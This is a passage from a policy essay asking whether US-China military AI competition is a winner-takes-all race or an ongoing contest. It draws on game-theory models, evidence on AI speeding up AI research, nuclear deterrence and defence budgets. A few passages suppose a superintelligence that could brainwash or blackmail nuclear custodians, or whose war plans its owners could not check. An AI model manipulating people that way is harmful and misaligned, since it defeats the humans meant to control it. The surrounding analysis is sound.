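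The argument fails if one round can end the game. A state that has disarmed or subordinated its rival does not have to fear what the rival will do next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of a pause in AI development, in which two governments each choose whether to pause or secretly advance. A secret advance, or breakout, that the other side discovers too late is "absorbing", meaning that there are no later moves in which to punish it. Each government then compares the value of the pause with the value of a successful breakout, and the threat of later retaliation does not affect its choice.

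In a case between endless repetition and a single round, cheating on the agreement to spend 5 also brings some chance of permanent victory, after which the winner takes the full 100 in every later round and the loser gets nothing. If that chance is 10 per cent, the weight a government must put on the next round for the agreement to hold rises from 0.43 to 0.55. If it is above about 27 per cent, the agreement cannot hold at any weight, because the cheat then expects more in each later round than the 45 it would get by keeping the agreement. Patience normally helps to sustain an agreement, but above this threshold it makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government values permanent victory most.

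### Raising decisiveness

So far *r* has been 1. At higher values, a small lead in spending brings a larger share, so each state has more reason to spend. If *r* is 2 or less, two equal rivals each spend 25*r* out of a prize of 100. At *r* = 2, they spend 50 each, which uses up the entire prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that, in general, contests of this kind consume the full prize at any *r* of 2 or more. Above 2, no fixed amount is best for both sides, so each has to vary its spending unpredictably.

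The next table also shows the share a side gets if it spends 10 per cent more than its rival, and how much weight the sides would have to give the next round for an agreement to spend 5 to hold.

| Decisiveness, *r* | Share with 10% more spending | Each side spends without an agreement | Each side is left with | Weight needed for an agreement at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.33 |
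| 1 | 52% | 25 | 25 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 55% | 50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 50 on average | 0 on average | 0.51 |
| No limit | 100% | 50 on average | 0 on average | 0.53 |

As *r* grows, the contest approaches winner-takes-all. Hirshleifer compares this limit to the combat equations of the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which the force that is larger after adjusting for fighting effectiveness always wins. The contest and the race are therefore the low and high ends of one scale of decisiveness, with targeting software near the low end and superintelligence near the high end.

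Decisiveness is separate from finality, as the last column shows. Even if the side that spends slightly more takes everything, an agreement can hold when states give the next round a weight of at least 0.53, provided the whole prize is open again in that round. This is only moderately harder than at *r* = 1, and at *r* = 2 the agreement is slightly easier to keep than at *r* = 1. Higher decisiveness makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes a return to open competition worse for both sides, and the two effects partly cancel. A chance of permanent victory weakens the agreement much more than higher decisiveness does.

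### When states spend nothing

Hirshleifer's main criticism of the ratio formula is that it makes complete peace impossible, because if both sides spend nothing, either can take the whole prize with the smallest effort. He proposes making the shares depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead, so that a side that spends nothing still keeps some of the prize. With a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 0.04 (measured on a different scale from the ratio formula's), both sides can spend nothing and keep 50 each without any agreement, because the first unit of spending brings in no more than it costs.

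The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has the same mathematical form, with capability minus safety in place of spending. That is why equal rivals in their model kept all their precautions when decisiveness was low enough.

The choice of formula also affects unequal contests. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. Under the difference formula, the first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still keeps 7 per cent of the prize. Under the ratio formula with *r* = 1, the second side would spend 16 against the other's 64 and win 20 per cent.

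Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay effective. He thinks the difference formula suits wars with places of refuge, poor information and victors who tire. The difference formula is probably closer to the American and Chinese case, because either country could spend nothing on military AI and still keep most of its strength in the rest of its armed forces. If the difference formula is the better fit, the example with a prize of 100 overstates how much the two must spend and how hard it is for them to stop.

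### Leads that come and go

A contest without a permanent winner may be no calmer than a race, as work on contests with many successive battles suggests. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard types. In this field, the winner of a "race" is the first player to win a set number of battles, and the winner of a "tug-of-war" is the first to lead by a set number of wins.

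Both types have a *discouragement effect*. When one player gets ahead, the other sees little chance of winning and makes less effort, so the leader can relax too. Total effort stays below the value of the prize, and in a tug-of-war this is true no matter how large a lead is needed to win.

The effect largely disappears when a lead can always be reversed. Deng and colleagues give the example of a contest in which a player must win a set number of battles in a row. A single defeat wipes out the leader's progress, so the player who is behind always has a reason to keep fighting. When the required run of wins is long, the two players together spend almost the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can work similarly.

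These contests have a final winner, so they are not pure contests for relative power, but the result still matters for military AI. If methods spread quickly and no lead lasts, neither side may ever fall far enough behind to give up, and the competition could be more expensive than one in which one side gets far ahead. Agreements are easier to sustain when a competition has no end point, but without an agreement, the lack of an end point can also keep spending high.

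### When arming is rational

Each state that spends 25 in the example is making its best reply to the other, but that does not make the build-up a good policy if an agreement was available. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) judges a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. By this standard, if a state's circumstances require it to arm, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if it is poorly matched to those circumstances. The resulting arms race reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely.

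In the repeated contest, the two governments do better to keep an agreement than to return to open competition if both care enough about the next round to sustain it and each can see what the other is doing. A government has good reason to arm if the other would cheat anyway, or if a single round might decide the whole contest.

Much therefore depends on what kind of state the rival is. Glaser's later essay *Fear Factor* (2024) separates greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and clear resolve. The security dilemma makes responding to an insecure state less simple. In Richardson's terms, a greedy state has a high grievance and would arm anyway, while much of an insecure state's arming is a reaction that restraint might reduce.

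Arming can also make both sides worse off by changing how wars are fought. Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much military advantage. Glaser's example is a build-up that makes attacking easier than defending. But Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a greater advantage for the attacker can improve outcomes under certain conditions.

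Governments may also misjudge their circumstances. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, compares two American crash programmes that rested on mistaken fears. Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project to keep Nazi Germany from having the only bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article says the scientists were still right to press ahead, given how little they knew. It is much more critical of the missile build-up that followed the supposed Soviet lead of the late 1950s. The US Army and Navy had doubted that this lead existed, but policymakers sidelined their views, and the true Soviet numbers stayed secret for years.

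Mistakes of this kind may be especially likely with AI. The article cites AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake AI progress fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match abilities nobody has.

### The realist reply

Realists, who hold that states must rely on their own strength because no higher authority protects them, reply that even a temporary advantage is worth having, because a state can use it to coerce its rival while it lasts. Scharre partly agrees, arguing that an advantage, besides making a rival more cautious, may give a state a favourable balance of power in its region and so more political influence. Fear of such coercion drove the missile build-up, since American experts believed that the Soviet Union could use its supposed lead for blackmail.

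The worked example partly allows for this, since a cheat gets 27.6 more of the prize than its fair half during the round when it is ahead. But it assumes that these gains end with the lead, and gains from coercion may last longer. A state that seizes an island or forces a rival out of an alliance may keep what it won after the rival catches up.

Suppose the cheat keeps an extra 10 in every later round, a little over a third of what it gained. The weight needed to sustain the agreement to spend 5 then rises from 0.43 to about 0.60. If the cheat keeps 20 or more, no weight is enough. Temporary leads can therefore break an agreement much as a chance of permanent victory can, even if the technology has no finish line.

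The realist reply is strongest where a short lead in military AI would let a state seize something hard to win back, such as territory. It is weaker where the rival can refuse a demand and wait a year or two to catch up, or where the rival's nuclear forces make the demand too dangerous to enforce. Even where the reply is right, it applies to both states, so each must expect the other to exploit any lead it gains.

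## Whether military AI has a finish line

A lead in military AI would end the competition only if it allowed a country to overcome its rival's nuclear forces and the rival could never recover. No country has such a lead today. People who believe in a finish line expect a country to reach it by using AI to speed up AI development. The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast AI could improve and what a far better system could do to a rival's submarines, missiles and command networks.

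### The case for a finish line

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a finish line at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. If that work went into weapons, he thinks a century of military progress could take less than a decade.

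Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years would create the same gap. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves very suddenly.

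Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not show what would happen to a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, as well as missile launchers that move by road. Tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside a rival's territory, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. AI hackers might shut down a rival's armed forces even before the leading side had built any of these weapons.

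Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also worry that AI could expose submarines at sea and make missile defence effective, and they see AI-run research as a path to a lasting lead. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A country with subnuclear dominance would be far superior in every kind of fighting below the nuclear level but could still be unable to disarm its rival. Only a strategic monopoly would be the decisive advantage that the race model requires.

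### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A fixed lead in time can become a much larger lead in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose two countries develop AI along the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are always twice as good. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months, they become four times as good, and at six weeks, 16 times as good. If progress slows to one doubling a year, they are only about 1.4 times as good.

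Much therefore depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for this. They measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. More efficient algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, so that the systems can do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

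ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. ε₁ is the direct effect of more efficient algorithms on the rate of new improvements, ε₂ is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and ε₃ is the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. If ε₁ is 0.4 and the effect through AI capability (ε₂ε₃) is also 0.4, the total is 0.8, and growth slows down unless companies keep adding researchers and chips. If ε₂ε₃ is 0.8 instead, the total is 1.2, and growth speeds up even with the same researchers and chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find.

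In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress would accelerate by itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI capability. They found that it would if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, and that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. By this estimate, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is too weak to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger.

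Two months later, the non-profit METR published its findings from 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But it found that AI could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the main stages of training, as the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*.

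Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed could be a one-time increase. If the gains were compounding, the pace would keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, and a year of data from a growing company cannot show that.

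OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own measurements for 2026. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

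The first step of Aschenbrenner's argument has much more support now than when he wrote it, because AI does a good deal of the work of building AI. The evidence does not yet show that the process sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could get better at AI research without improving as much at other things. A system that writes excellent training code may be little help in finding a submarine, because the search depends on sensors, ships and knowledge of the sea.

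### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear forces

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not protect a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To escape that danger, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed or disabled all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon's chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

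A first strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per weapon, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives. Real failures would not be independent, and a single software fault or wrong assumption could spare many weapons at once.

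The rival could also make the attacker's task harder by adding cheap decoys, which would force the attacker to sort many more signals. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to lakes inside their own territory, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. They could also hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

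Hacking would probably disable command networks only temporarily. The attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the rival restored control. Nuclear forces already isolate many of their systems from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they could isolate them much more strictly. For radio communication, they could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked.

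Missile defence is harder, because the attacker can choose how to get around it. Missiles can change course unpredictably and release decoys. Even if a defence could stop every missile, a desperate government might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that people can set limits of this kind on a superintelligence. They write that asking whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about the value of trying to define something nobody can yet conceive of. A threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

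This is a fair reason to be less confident, and Fearon's case does contain guesses. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. But some of the limits he describes do not depend on how intelligent the AI is. If a general picks a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not know the result beforehand without information about the toss. It would also be limited to what its sensors could detect.

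The gorilla comparison is also a poor argument for racing. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything physics allows, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own, and the rational policy would be to stop all such work everywhere. A leader also couldn't test a disarming strike in advance, so the government would have to risk its cities on the AI's own estimate that the strike would work. The more the system exceeded human understanding, the less its owners could check that estimate.

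Fearon's case is weakest on timing. Building new submarines or launchers takes years, and he accepts that the speed of a response would depend on politics and organisation. If Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI will advance, a rival that began to respond only after the breakthrough might be too late. But a country can add decoys, disperse its weapons and isolate its command systems now, without knowing which weapon a superintelligence might invent. A decisive advantage would therefore require both a very sudden advance in AI and an unprepared rival.

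### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson's main claim is that a military lead lasts only if the leader conquers, cripples or permanently subordinates its rival. They base this on how quickly AI knowledge spreads. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design now used in most language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results.

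In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which did extra computation on a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

The four months between the public releases of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had o1 before releasing it. A government could also keep a military system secret. Its rivals would then lack the proof of success that helped DeepSeek and would have to rely much more on spies.

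Companies can also copy a model by *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation helps a follower catch up, but it requires access to the leader's model, and a defence ministry would not sell access to its best one.

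Theft could do more to erode an American lead. Arbel and Tokson note that AI models sit in the networked data centres of private companies, which are easier targets than the places where governments keep nuclear secrets. Aschenbrenner likewise warned in 2024 that American laboratories were trivially easy for China to infiltrate, and that it could steal either the algorithms or a finished model. He concludes that the United States should lock down its laboratories, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that faster American development also advances China's systems. Both accept that the lead is fragile under present security, but they disagree about whether better security could protect it for long enough to matter.

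Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. They explain that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical skills that people cannot learn from a paper, while advances in AI spread through publications, commercial access to models and the hiring of researchers.

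But AI depends on chips, so part of an AI lead may last as long as a lead in lithography. Colin Kahl estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Computing power also matters for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI agents produce more ideas than a company can test, the country with more chips will advance faster even after its rival has copied its algorithms.

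This advantage may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers. Aschenbrenner thought that electricity, more than chips, would limit the largest data centres, and that China was better placed to supply it. Over the previous decade, China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

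A lead can last for decades without ending a competition. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft, but those aircraft have not disarmed Russia or China.

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. They say that unless self-improvement brings exponential growth, competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. But in the example of the two countries six months apart, a follower that has the same resources and copies nothing stays six months behind at any pace. Under steady exponential growth, the leader's systems stay better by the same ratio, which rises only if the growth rate keeps rising. A slowdown narrows the gap in capability, and copying or theft shortens the delay.

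The speed of AI progress also affects how much diffusion matters. If capability doubles every six months, a four-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 16 times as good. Quick copying would then be less reassuring, because the leader might have time to act before the follower copied its systems. The leader would still have to defeat or subordinate a nuclear power to make its lead permanent, so whether it could do so depends largely on whether Fearon is right about nuclear forces.

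### Why adoption has no finish line

A government can have the best AI and still get less from it than a rival does. Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing on several fronts, including the best models, computing power, world markets and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others, and he expects each country to lead in different parts of AI. He already finds the difference between the best American and Chinese models marginal for many practical jobs, such as translation and routine programming.

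*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), an essay published by Just Security and also carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that countries will keep finding new uses for AI, whereas building a nuclear weapon or landing on the Moon had a clear endpoint. It adds that countries will benefit most if they put inventions into widespread use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. He holds that they shift the balance of power as they spread through whole economies over decades, so a country that spreads them widely can gain more than the country that invented them.

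Armed forces have to do a great deal of ordinary work to adopt AI. Fearon gives the example of an AI that finds a brilliant way to run drone swarms. The country still has to build the factories and settle thousands of production details, and its armed forces have to decide how to train with the drones and who will command them. People disagree about these decisions and often hide what they know. Fearon suggests that the country that gains most may be the one that best reorganises its defence industry, and that this will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

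Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could do much of this work itself. He expects that once AI solves robotics, robots will build more factories and production will grow very quickly. That might shorten adoption from decades to years, but existing factories would still have to build the first robots, and a build-up on that scale would be hard to hide. The adoption argument is strong for the AI that armed forces use now but weaker for superintelligence. It gives a reason to expect delay, but does not show that the delay would be long enough for rivals to respond.

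### Which uses fit which model

Competition over drones and targeting software fits the model of a contest for relative power, because no new version of either would disarm a nuclear opponent. Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better sensors and weapons.

A temporary lead in these systems can still decide a local war. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Fearon worries that China could use AI targeting to disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan, before the Americans had adapted. Because captured territory is hard to win back, the result of such a war can be somewhat final, like the result of a race, even when the wider competition has no finish line.

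Cyber operations can be more decisive, but usually for a short time. A country that could find every weakness in its own networks and disable its rival's command systems would have a large advantage in a conventional war. Fearon is unsure whether this is realistic. The rival could repair its systems, and similar AI would help it find the intruders. If both sides have such tools, neither can be sure that its own forces will work when ordered to fight, so both may be more reluctant to start a war. Cyber operations therefore fit the contest model with high decisiveness and low finality, except where an attack opens the way for an invasion or a strike on nuclear forces.

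The race model could fit the whole competition only in the case of superintelligence. The leader's AI research would have to accelerate faster than its methods leaked, and the leader would have to turn that advantage into working weapons before its rival protected its nuclear forces. The leader would also have to control the AI system that designed the weapons. There is evidence of some acceleration, but not of a self-sustaining process or a way to disarm a prepared nuclear power. The contest model is the better guide for now, though acceleration that continued without more chips or researchers would be a good reason to reconsider.

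## What the United States and China say, spend and field

The contest model may describe the technology better, but governments act on what they believe. Leaders who think military AI has a finish line could race towards one that does not exist. American officials often talk about a race, yet most of what they describe and buy fits a contest for relative power. There is less evidence on China, but it also suggests a contest.

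### American statements

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On the same page, it compares this to the space race, which implies a finish line. But the plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". A country can have more or less of these advantages and, unlike a Moon landing, they can be lost. In the quotation at the front of the plan, Trump wants the United States to "achieve and maintain" its dominance.

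The White House plan seeks to encourage American companies to release models that anyone in the world can download and modify, because such models could become global standards. This policy would make little sense in a race to a goal, since a government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would hardly want its rival to download its companies' models. Other policies, such as stricter enforcement of chip export controls and more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, would suit either a race or a contest for relative power. The plan also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American and rival security forces have adopted AI, and to adjust American programmes to the results, which is sensible in a contest for relative power.

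Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race with no set end in his 9 January 2026 strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He writes that it "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and elsewhere calls it a race "to maintain Military AI Dominance", which implies that the United States is already ahead. He wants to measure success by how quickly units adopt and update their systems, and to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

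The memorandum sets up seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management and access to commercial models for three million staff. None of them is an attempt to build superintelligence, though the memorandum has a classified annex. Hegseth's strategy relies on private companies to build the best models and concentrates on getting them into use. Official advice has come closer to the race model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

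Trump's slogan is the clearest statement of the race model. On 14 September 2026 he posted that "whoever wins AI, wins!", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. But he also wrote that the United States was ahead of its competitors and would stay there, which describes a continuing lead rather than a final victory. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that the day before, he had worried about ceding America's "edge" over China and argued that winning would help to deal with the risks of AI.

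Trump also said in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated the claim half true because experts put the lead at a few months. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a large lead lets the leader take more precautions without losing, but Trump concludes from the lead that the country should not slow down at all. That makes more sense if he values each extra bit of advantage for its own sake, as a state does in a contest for relative power, though a social media post may not reflect any such reasoning.

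### Chinese plans and military writing

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The goal resembles a race in having a date, but a country can lose that position after gaining it, and gaining it does not disarm other countries. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described "intelligent warfare" as a coming stage in how all armed forces fight.

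Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American scholars call much the same idea "hyperwar". Both groups worry about being slower than the enemy in battle. Because this worry is about relative speed, it would remain however far each side had advanced.

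President Xi Jinping said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. Chinese diplomats use milder language. On the day of Trump's post, according to Yeni Şafak, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "malicious competition" and called for development that benefits everyone. Such diplomatic statements are weak evidence about military plans, because a government that was behind would have good reason to call for restraint whether or not it meant to practise any.

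### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that Chinese leaders, at least in public, are not obviously talking or acting as if they wanted to get there first. They also see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. American conduct is mixed too, because Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, the main ingredient of superintelligence. Selling those chips to their only serious rival would be very hard to explain if American leaders believed that the first superintelligence would decide the future.

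There is some evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had begun talking about superintelligence. American officials believe that China is testing AI that makes battlefield decisions on its own and developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. But a country can do all this without trying to build superintelligence. Autonomous drones are evidence that China is competing in military AI, which Rendall and colleagues do not deny.

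A better objection is that China may want superintelligence but lack the means to pursue it. By Kahl's figures, Chinese companies have only a small share of the world's AI computing power. A government with so few chips might put them into factories and drones because it could not win a race to superintelligence now, and it would have no reason to publicize any hope of winning one later. Its public behaviour would then look much like that of a government with no interest in superintelligence.

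If China obtained many more chips, how it used them would help distinguish between the two explanations. If companies spread them over ordinary products, that would support Rendall and colleagues. If the state gathered them into a single closed project, that would suggest scarcity had been the main restraint. A secret project of that kind could already exist, though it would be as hard to hide as an American one. The claim is therefore a reasonable description of what China is doing in 2026, but a much weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they had a real chance of winning.

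### Wallace's test for an arms race

Whether the two countries are in an arms race depends on their military spending, under a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979 and Scharre applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. At least two countries must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Pressure from the rivalry, rather than unrelated domestic forces, must cause the growth. The countries must also have roughly comparable forces and closely linked foreign and defence policies.

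In 2021 Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about forces and policies but not the one about spending. The best estimate he had, from Bloomberg Government, put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in fiscal 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised total military spending by less than 1 per cent.

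In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is far above Wallace's threshold even after adjusting for inflation. But $350 billion of the request depends on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. In June, Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* reported that Senator Mitch McConnell considered it "safe to conclude" that Congress would not pass one.

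The 42 per cent increase implies a budget of about $1.06 trillion for fiscal 2026. If Congress approves only the regular $1.15 trillion for 2027, spending will grow by about 9 per cent, or about 6 per cent after inflation of 3 per cent. Whether the United States meets its half of Wallace's test could therefore depend on an argument about budget procedure. The growth also started from a fairly low level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the defence budget it recommends at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

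### Spending on AI and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would increase funding for drones far faster than the total. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests and develops drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

Part of this increase comes from relabelling existing spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" spending on all unmanned systems, including purchases, maintenance and training. The previous budget request is a fairer starting point. It included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, according to the New York Times reporters Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian in *US, China race to build AI weapons* (April 2026). If the categories match, requested funding for these systems still grew roughly fourfold in a single year.

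The request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Drones and AI infrastructure together would make up between 6 and 7 per cent of the whole request, nearly ten times the share that Scharre reported for 2020. The comparison is loose because the older figure covered only research and development, while the new one includes airframes and spare parts for drones that may contain little AI.

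Nearly all of this money is in the reconciliation request, so Congress may never approve it. According to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, a House committee put $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in its regular bill and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's bill has an additional $3 billion for the group. Even the House figure is more than four times what the group had in 2026, but either sum is a tiny part of a budget of more than $1 trillion.

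No comparable figures exist for China. Frenkel and colleagues report that some researchers think China spends about as much as the United States, but they give no total. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above normal on Wallace's scale but short of an arms race. Most outside analysts believe that China spends more than it announces. The true growth rate would be higher only if the unannounced spending were growing faster than the announced budget, which is possible for a new AI programme.

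Wallace's requirement that the rivalry cause the growth is also only partly met. The Senate committee names China first among the threats behind its bill, but it also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea, and adds that American operations in 2026 revealed low stocks of munitions. Much of the money goes to such needs, including $47.2 billion in the Senate bill for munitions and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

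On the available figures, the United States and China do not both pass the test. Scharre reached the same conclusion, mainly because he considered the sums for military AI trivial. That is no longer true of what the Pentagon wants to spend, though it may still be true of what Congress allows.

Better accounting would not remove the uncertainty. Governments classify much of their military spending, and the Pentagon spreads its AI spending across many programmes. Private companies pay for most AI development, and a military that rents a commercial model benefits from research that cost far more than the contract. China also uses financial incentives to steer private companies towards military AI, so some of its effort may never appear in a defence budget. Spending is also a poor measure of software strength, because one good targeting program can run on ten thousand drones.

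### The Beijing parade and the American response

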